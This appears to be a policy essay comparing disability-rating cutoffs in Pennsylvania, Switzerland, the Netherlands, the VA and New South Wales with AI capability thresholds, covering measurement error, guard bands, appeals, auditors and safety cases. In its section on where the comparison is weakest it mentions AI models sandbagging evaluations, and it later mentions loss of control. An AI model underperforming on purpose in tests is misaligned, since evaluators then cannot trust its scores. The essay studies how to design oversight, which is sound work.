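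Justice Baer dissented, arguing that the legislature had made a policy choice to use up-to-date medicine and had left the ratings to licensed doctors. The New Mexico Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument in 1996. The court thought it was impractical for legislators to write their own impairment standards, and feared that a ban on adopting experts' revisions would make ratings less accurate. WorkComp Writer listed several other states with similar wording, including Arizona, Louisiana and Wyoming. California's AI law likewise relies on developers' own safety frameworks.

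Better examiners could not have solved the problem in *Protz*. Suppose a new edition reduces every rating by a fifth. Ten doctors might all rate a worker at 60% under the old edition and 48% under the new one. Their inter-rater reliability would be perfect both times, but the worker would now fall below the 50% cutoff. The legislature could offset the change by lowering the cutoff to 40%, but nobody has to consider doing so under a law that adopts new editions automatically.

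### A fixed edition and a lower cutoff

Pennsylvania's legislature replaced the procedure in October 2018, sixteen months after the Supreme Court struck it down. The new law names the second printing of the sixth edition, so later editions have no effect unless the legislature adopts them. It also lowers the cutoff from 50% to 35%.

Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 35% would offset a new edition that reduced ratings by 30%. Claimants had argued that some injuries rated above 50% under the fourth edition fell below 50% under the sixth. But one earlier claimant had argued that ratings for other injuries went up, and a single lower cutoff can't correct for changes in both directions. The lower cutoff would have made no difference to Protz, whose rating was 10%.

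Sherri Connelly, the woman with the 5% rating, challenged the new law. She had injured her wrist in January 1994, and a doctor rated her impairment 29 years later. She argued that a fixed edition would become outdated. McCullough rejected the argument on 31 August 2026, following earlier decisions that the legislature may adopt an existing standard as its own.

Connelly's objection is still a reasonable criticism of the policy. Her doctor found that the sixth edition's table for her pain condition did not adequately represent her injury, so he used the tables for nerve injuries, which gave a higher rating. A doctor can sometimes work around a poor table this way, but another doctor might not, and neither could use a better table until the legislature acted.

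Alaska compromises by having a state board choose when doctors start using a new edition of the Guides. The board must hold a public meeting to choose the date within 90 days of the edition's release. This gives doctors time for training, but the board decides only the date. In New South Wales, assessors must use the guidelines in force on the day of the assessment, so a revision can also change a worker's rating there. But those guidelines come from a public regulator rather than a private association.

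## Comparing the cases: graded obligations or bright lines

In New South Wales and Pennsylvania, workers' rights changed because somebody moved a cutoff or rewrote a rating guide, while their injuries stayed the same. A frontier developer can change both the cutoff and the test for its own models. The table compares who controls what in the eight cases.

| Case | Quantity | Examiner | Who gains from an error | Who can contest the result | Shape of the obligation |
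|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research threshold | Speed of AI progress against a baseline | Anthropic, with reviews by METR | Anthropic, if the estimate is too low | Nobody outside has a right to | One line, at double the baseline |
| Biological and cyber thresholds | What a model can do or help people do | The developer and testers it invites | The developer, if the score is too low | Nobody outside, under the frameworks themselves | One or two levels per danger |
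| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | The developer | The developer, if the count is too low | EU: the provider and the Commission. California: the Attorney General, by suing | One line |
| Swiss pensions | Lost earning power | Doctors, then officials | The claimant if too high, the insurer if too low | Claimant and insurer | Point by point from 40% to 70%, with a step at each end |
| Dutch insurance | Share of earlier pay the claimant can no longer earn | A doctor, then an assessor with software | The claimant if too high, the former employer if too low | Claimant and former employer | Five steps |
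| US veterans' ratings | Severity of each condition | VA examiners | The veteran if too high, the VA's budget if too low | The veteran | Steps of ten points |
| IQ in death penalty cases | IQ and everyday skills | Experts for each side, then a judge | The prisoner if too low, the prosecution if too high | Both sides | One line, with a hearing for scores just above it |
| Workers' compensation | Impairment of the whole person | A doctor | The worker if too high, the insurer if too low | Both sides, on limited grounds | Bright lines, softened in New South Wales by an extra year of payments |

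The most stubborn disputes were about rules rather than noisy measurement, so more careful examiners would not have settled them. The VA and its court disagreed about whether to count the benefit of medication. Pennsylvania's judges disagreed about who may write a rating guide, and Supreme Court justices disagreed about how to combine Joseph Smith's IQ scores. Anthropic's readers disagreed about which years to use as a baseline.

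People who knew where the cutoffs were also changed their behavior. Dutch assessors raised the ratings of low-paid applicants near a cutoff, and Austrian pensioners kept their earnings just below a limit. A developer can just as easily plan a training run to end slightly below a compute threshold.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Disability claimants usually gain from a high rating, while AI developers gain from a low one. The IQ cases are an exception, because a prisoner with a low score may avoid execution. Courts in those cases worry about poor effort, as AI evaluators worry about sandbagging. But psychologists have validity tests with cutoffs based on how genuine patients perform, and evaluators of a new model have no such reference group. They can compare the model with earlier ones or check whether it solves hard problems but fails easier ones, though both methods give weaker evidence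 than a validity test.

Disability agencies also have far more cases than AI companies do. Suppose that two examiners disagree about 40% of borderline cases. To estimate that figure to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, an agency would need about 90 borderline cases that two examiners have rated independently. The VA handles thousands of claims a day. If twelve AI companies each assessed four models a year, and two independent teams rated every one, it would take about two years to collect 90 pairs of ratings even if every model were borderline, and the tests would have changed by then.

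On the other hand, mistakes about AI models may not last as long as wrong disability ratings, which can stand for years. Suppose that new models gain 5 points every six months and that tests have a standard error of 5 points. A test would miss a model 3 points above the threshold 27% of the time, but its successor, 8 points above, only 5% of the time. However, six months is long enough for someone to steal a model or carry out an attack with it, which a later test cannot undo.

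The cases differ most in who is harmed by a mistake. When an agency wrongly denies a claim, the claimant loses money and so has a strong reason to object. When a developer misses a dangerous capability, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the assessment and may never have used the model. The disability record is therefore a good guide to how measurement fails near a cutoff, but not to how often someone will notice the failure.

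### Who can contest a finding

The right to a second opinion can matter as much as the quality of the first. A single examiner correctly places a case 3 points above the cutoff 73% of the time. If a rejected claimant can get a new, independent rating that replaces the first, the chance of a correct result rises to 92%. Now suppose the case is an AI model and only the developer can ask for a repeat. The developer will ask when the first result is above the cutoff, so the chance of a correct result falls to 53%, even though the examiners are equally good.

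One-sided appeals also lead to wrong awards in disability systems. A claimant 3 points below the cutoff would get the pension 47% of the time with a second chance and 27% without one. But an insurer or employer can often appeal too, while there may be no one with standing to appeal a finding that a model is below a threshold.

Most of the people who review such findings belong to the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists bodies such as the AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind and a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, which reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. OpenAI also published guidelines for training runs in September 2026. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, under the guidelines another team member looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent, and the training team must reply. This should catch some mistakes, although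 the dissenter still depends on the company for a salary.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that the law require audits and "embedded evaluators", who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It matters who chooses the auditors. New South Wales will take the choice of assessor away from workers and insurers in 2027, and a regulator could likewise take the choice of auditor away from AI developers.

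An auditor also needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make structured, standard claims about risk that others can verify, and worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. An injured worker can point to the line in the rating table that a doctor misread, but an outsider has no comparable line to check when told that a model does not "significantly help" a novice.

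### Rules, standards and slopes

Legal scholars have long debated a related choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers set in advance, and a standard as one whose content is set only after people have acted. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate choice, and compares what different kinds of law cost to write and apply.

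Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls a law "smooth" if a small change in the facts makes a small change in the consequences, and "bumpy" otherwise. Kolber distinguishes this from the choice between bright-line rules and standards. Bumpy laws are common. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, observes that a tiny difference in harm or blame can change a punishment drastically.

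| | Bright line | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Content fixed in advance | California's 10^26 operations | Swiss pensions between 40% and 69% |
| Content supplied later | OpenAI's High threshold for biology | A duty to take care in proportion to the danger |

US senators were debating something like the last of these in September 2026. Under the proposal described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The standard for reasonable steps could rise with a model's abilities, but an official would still have to decide whether a company had met it.

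Capability thresholds are closer to standards than to rules. Companies publish them in advance, but a committee decides most of what words such as "meaningful" mean when it reads the test results. Crossing a threshold has sudden consequences, as crossing a bright line does, but it is much harder to predict which results will count as crossing it.

Whether a detailed rule or a vague standard is cheaper depends partly on the number of cases. Suppose the rule costs $10 million more to develop but saves $20,000 of expert time per case. It pays for itself after 500 cases. The VA would reach that number within a day, while the twelve AI companies in the earlier example would take more than ten years. On cost alone, AI regulators can afford to judge models one by one. But that doesn't help them if the companies know far more than they do and can shape what counts as reasonable.

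### The case for bright lines

A company that knows its obligation in advance can prepare for it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that protections against biological and cyber misuse may need significant resources and a long lead time. It also warns that safety decisions may become ad hoc without predefined thresholds, which is a real danger when a competitor is about to release a model. Under a graded duty, managers can argue for slightly less monitoring each time, and no single reduction looks like a broken promise. Anthropic's repeated revisions show that a bright line is a weak commitment if the company can move it, so the case for bright lines is stronger when someone else controls them.

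A bright line is also easier to enforce. If every company above 10^26 operations must publish a framework, an inspector only needs to know which side of the line a company is on. The inspector would need a company's exact score to check compliance if the required monitoring rose with every point of capability.

Some bright lines hardly depend on capability scores. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks that even this short delay would help prevent a runaway loop in which each model immediately improves the next. Anyone with the logs can check whether 14 days have passed, but somebody still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier. A developer could avoid most arguments about that by applying the delay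 to every large model.

Another reason for bright lines is that some safeguards are of little use if a company provides them only in part. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, block an abuser or update a filter. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses all these powers over a copy that somebody has downloaded. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A developer loses the same powers over a stolen copy. Security does come in levels, since a company may be able to stop criminals but not a foreign state, but protecting nine of a model's ten copies does not provide 90% of the benefit.

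### The case for grading

Under a graded obligation, a small error has a small effect. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2020) argues that smoothing the law makes it less vulnerable to mistakes about where to draw lines. The Swiss reform introduced this kind of smoothing for disability degrees from 40% to 69%. Smaller steps also give claimants, assessors and developers less reason to aim for one side of a line.

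Graded obligations can also start earlier. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leaders, begins with preliminary tests that need few resources and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazardous ones. When logs of models' actions start to matter, a company that has kept them for a year will probably do it better than one that begins on the day its model crosses a threshold.

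The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too soon and leave the public exposed if they wait. A light duty that applies early lets them find out what a safeguard costs and whether it works before they require more. It is also easier to repeal than a heavy one.

However, grading obligations requires a suitable scale. Swiss psychiatrists' disability ratings had large errors relative to the graded range, and AI capability is even harder to grade because its scales lack equal units.

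Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want thresholds to be quantitative while allowing for uncertainty, so that people know when they are getting close to one. Few of the company thresholds they compare come near to meeting this standard. One exception is the AI company Magic's critical cyber threshold, which includes at least a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. With a measure like this, a company could attach lighter duties to a threefold fall.

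Jackson and colleagues propose combining test results and other evidence in a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. The conclusion would still depend on experts' assumptions where data are missing, but it would be a probability, which a developer can act on without claiming to know the exact score.

### How sure to be before acting

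Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, C1 the cost of needless safeguards and C2 the cost of a missed crossing. Safeguards are needless with probability 1 − *p*, and leaving them off is a mistake with probability *p*. Applying them has the lower expected cost when

*p* × C2 > (1 − *p*) × C1

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as needless safeguards, the developer should add safeguards once the probability of a crossing reaches 10%. If errors follow the normal curve and all true scores near the threshold were about equally likely before the test, this happens when the measured score is 1.28 standard errors below the threshold.

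| C2 as a multiple of C1 | Probability at which to act | Trigger, in standard errors below the threshold | Trigger if the standard error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | At the threshold |
| 9 | 10% | 1.28 | 6.4 points below |
| 19 | 5% | 1.64 | 8.2 points below |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 11.6 points below |

A guard band of 6.4 points therefore reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is as much as it reflects the test's precision. A developer that applies safeguards unless it is 95% confident that they are unnecessary treats a missed crossing as 19 times worse than a false alarm. Under a legal test of "more likely than not", the two mistakes count as equally bad, which is hard to defend when one of them leads to a wrongful execution.

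Nobody knows C2 for a biological attack or a loss of control over AI. The Forum says that risks from frontier AI are difficult to estimate partly because there is so little historical data. But the trigger shifts only slightly even when estimates of C2 differ widely. Someone who thinks a missed crossing is 99 times as bad as needless safeguards would set the trigger only about one standard error lower than someone who thinks it is nine times as bad. If a missed crossing were a million times as bad, however, the trigger would be 4.75 standard errors below the threshold, and its position would depend on very rare errors that no one has measured. It would then be simpler to apply the safeguards to every advanced model.

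C1 may also be smaller than it seems. With models improving by 5 points every six months, a guard band of 6.4 points makes safeguards start about eight months early. By contrast, a disability insurer that awards a pension by mistake may pay it for decades. This difference favours wider guard bands for AI, unless the safeguards delay something valuable, such as security research.

Under the same rule, a developer would require a higher probability of a crossing before acting if much of the harm fell on others. Suppose that C2 is nine times C1 for society as a whole, but the developer would bear only a tenth of C2 and all of C1. The developer's loss from a missed crossing is then 0.9 times its loss from needless safeguards, so it would act at a probability of 53% instead of 10%, even if its tests were honest and its arithmetic correct. Legal liability would bring the developer's threshold closer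 to 10%, but a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, so there is still good reason to let somebody else set the trigger.

### Biased tests and prior expectations

The standard error covers only random mistakes. If weak elicitation lowers every score by 8 points, as in the earlier example, the 10% trigger has to be 14.4 points below the threshold. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's first framework, Mowshowitz argued that no team of testers can find everything internet users will find after a release, so thresholds should allow for the difference.

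The trigger also depends on what evaluators expect. Suppose earlier results lead them to expect a true score about 10 points below the threshold, with a standard deviation of 5. The 10% trigger then moves from 6.4 points below the threshold to about 1 point above it, because an unexpectedly high score is more likely to be due to luck. The calculation is correct, but it lets a developer that expects little from its model remove the whole guard band. Since new models are usually more capable than earlier ones, evaluators should have to justify a low expectation before they see the score.

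### A separate trigger for each safeguard

The decision rule applies to each safeguard separately. In this invented example, the third column counts only the harm that a safeguard prevents in addition to the ones above it:

| Safeguard | Cost if needless | Harm prevented if needed | Probability at which to act | Trigger if the standard error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log everything the model does | 1 | 50 | 2% | 10.3 points below |
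| Admit only vetted users | 10 | 90 | 10% | 6.4 points below |
| Halt training | 100 | 100 | 50% | At the threshold |

Each safeguard has its own bright line, so the developer's total obligation grows with the score. This gives AI developers much of what the Swiss wanted from a graded system, without requiring every point of capability to mean the same thing. An error near one line changes only one safeguard, and the cheaper safeguards start at lower scores.

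Preparation time affects the order in which a company should work on safeguards. If strong security takes a year to build and models gain 10 points a year, the company has to start building it 10 points before the company needs it. So a company should start on its most demanding safeguard early, even if that safeguard takes effect at a bright line.

### Tiers, hazard levels and safety cases

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. It models the levels on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check that the safeguards match the risk.

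A common scale would remove a large source of disagreement, since each company now defines its own levels. Federal examiners could also challenge low findings. But the comparison with biosafety is optimistic, because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it has, while an AI developer has to discover what its model can do. Six months may be enough to write the levels, but probably not to find out how reliably two examiners would agree when assigning them.

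Toh and Jain propose tiered access to models. Models for education would be openly available, more capable models for research would require registration and monitoring, and frontier models would be open only to vetted organisations. An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. If these indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. The body could provisionally place a model one tier higher if its developer had not yet shown it to be safe.

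This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a disability claimant usually bears it. The highest-tier rule also makes the system stricter than it looks. Suppose a model is one standard error below the frontier tier on all four measures, and the measures' errors are independent. The model would score in the frontier tier 16% of the time on any one measure, but 50% of the time on at least one of the four. That may be a sensible margin, but a regulator should choose it deliberately, because adding a fifth measure would widen it.

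Safety cases, which Google already requires at its critical level, can reduce the need for capability lines. If every frontier system needs a safety case, nobody has to establish first that a system is over a threshold. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to justify developing and deploying a system.

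OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and states that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The decision is still yes or no, and in a borderline case the reviewer has no standard error to show how close the argument is to being good enough.

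Under OpenAI's guidelines, each senior reviewer has a veto, as 卜 also reports. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If three reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 94% of the time. If each also had an independent 10% chance of rejecting a sound argument, they would stop 27% of safe runs. Colleagues who read the same document will tend to miss the same flaws, so extra reviewers probably help less than they do in this calculation.

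OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, also proposes adjustable limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Reece quotes a passage that allows these limits to "evolve" as confidence in safety techniques increases. An adjustable limit is better than a fixed one if safeguards really improve, but it adds a second uncertain measurement. A company under commercial pressure could become more confident when it most wants to go ahead, so an outside body should judge whether the confidence is justified.

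### More examiners and a second look

A guard band only moves the jump in obligations to the edge of the band, where developers have the same reason to aim for the side with fewer obligations. Better measurement allows a narrower band.

Suppose four examiners assess a model independently, each with a standard error of 5 points. The standard error of their average is 2.5 points, so the 10% trigger moves from 6.4 to 3.2 points below the threshold. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the trigger moves only to 5.1 points below. Examiners who use the developer's own test results, as METR partly did, will share many of the developer's errors. A second team that builds its own tests and tools is therefore more useful than several teams that review the same file.

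Testing every case several times is expensive, and most of the benefit comes from retesting cases near the cutoff. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 20 points below a cutoff to 20 points above it. If every case gets a second independent test and the result is based on the average of the two scores, the number of wrong results falls by 29%. If only cases with a first score within 5 points of the cutoff are retested, it falls by 27%, with a quarter as many second tests.

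New South Wales, by contrast, normally allows only one assessment, however close the result is to a cutoff. Under a simple review rule for AI models, any score within one standard error of a trigger would go to a second team that doesn't know the first result. The safeguards should stay on during the review. The review also has to be automatic, because a developer that can decide when to ask for one will ask only after a high score.
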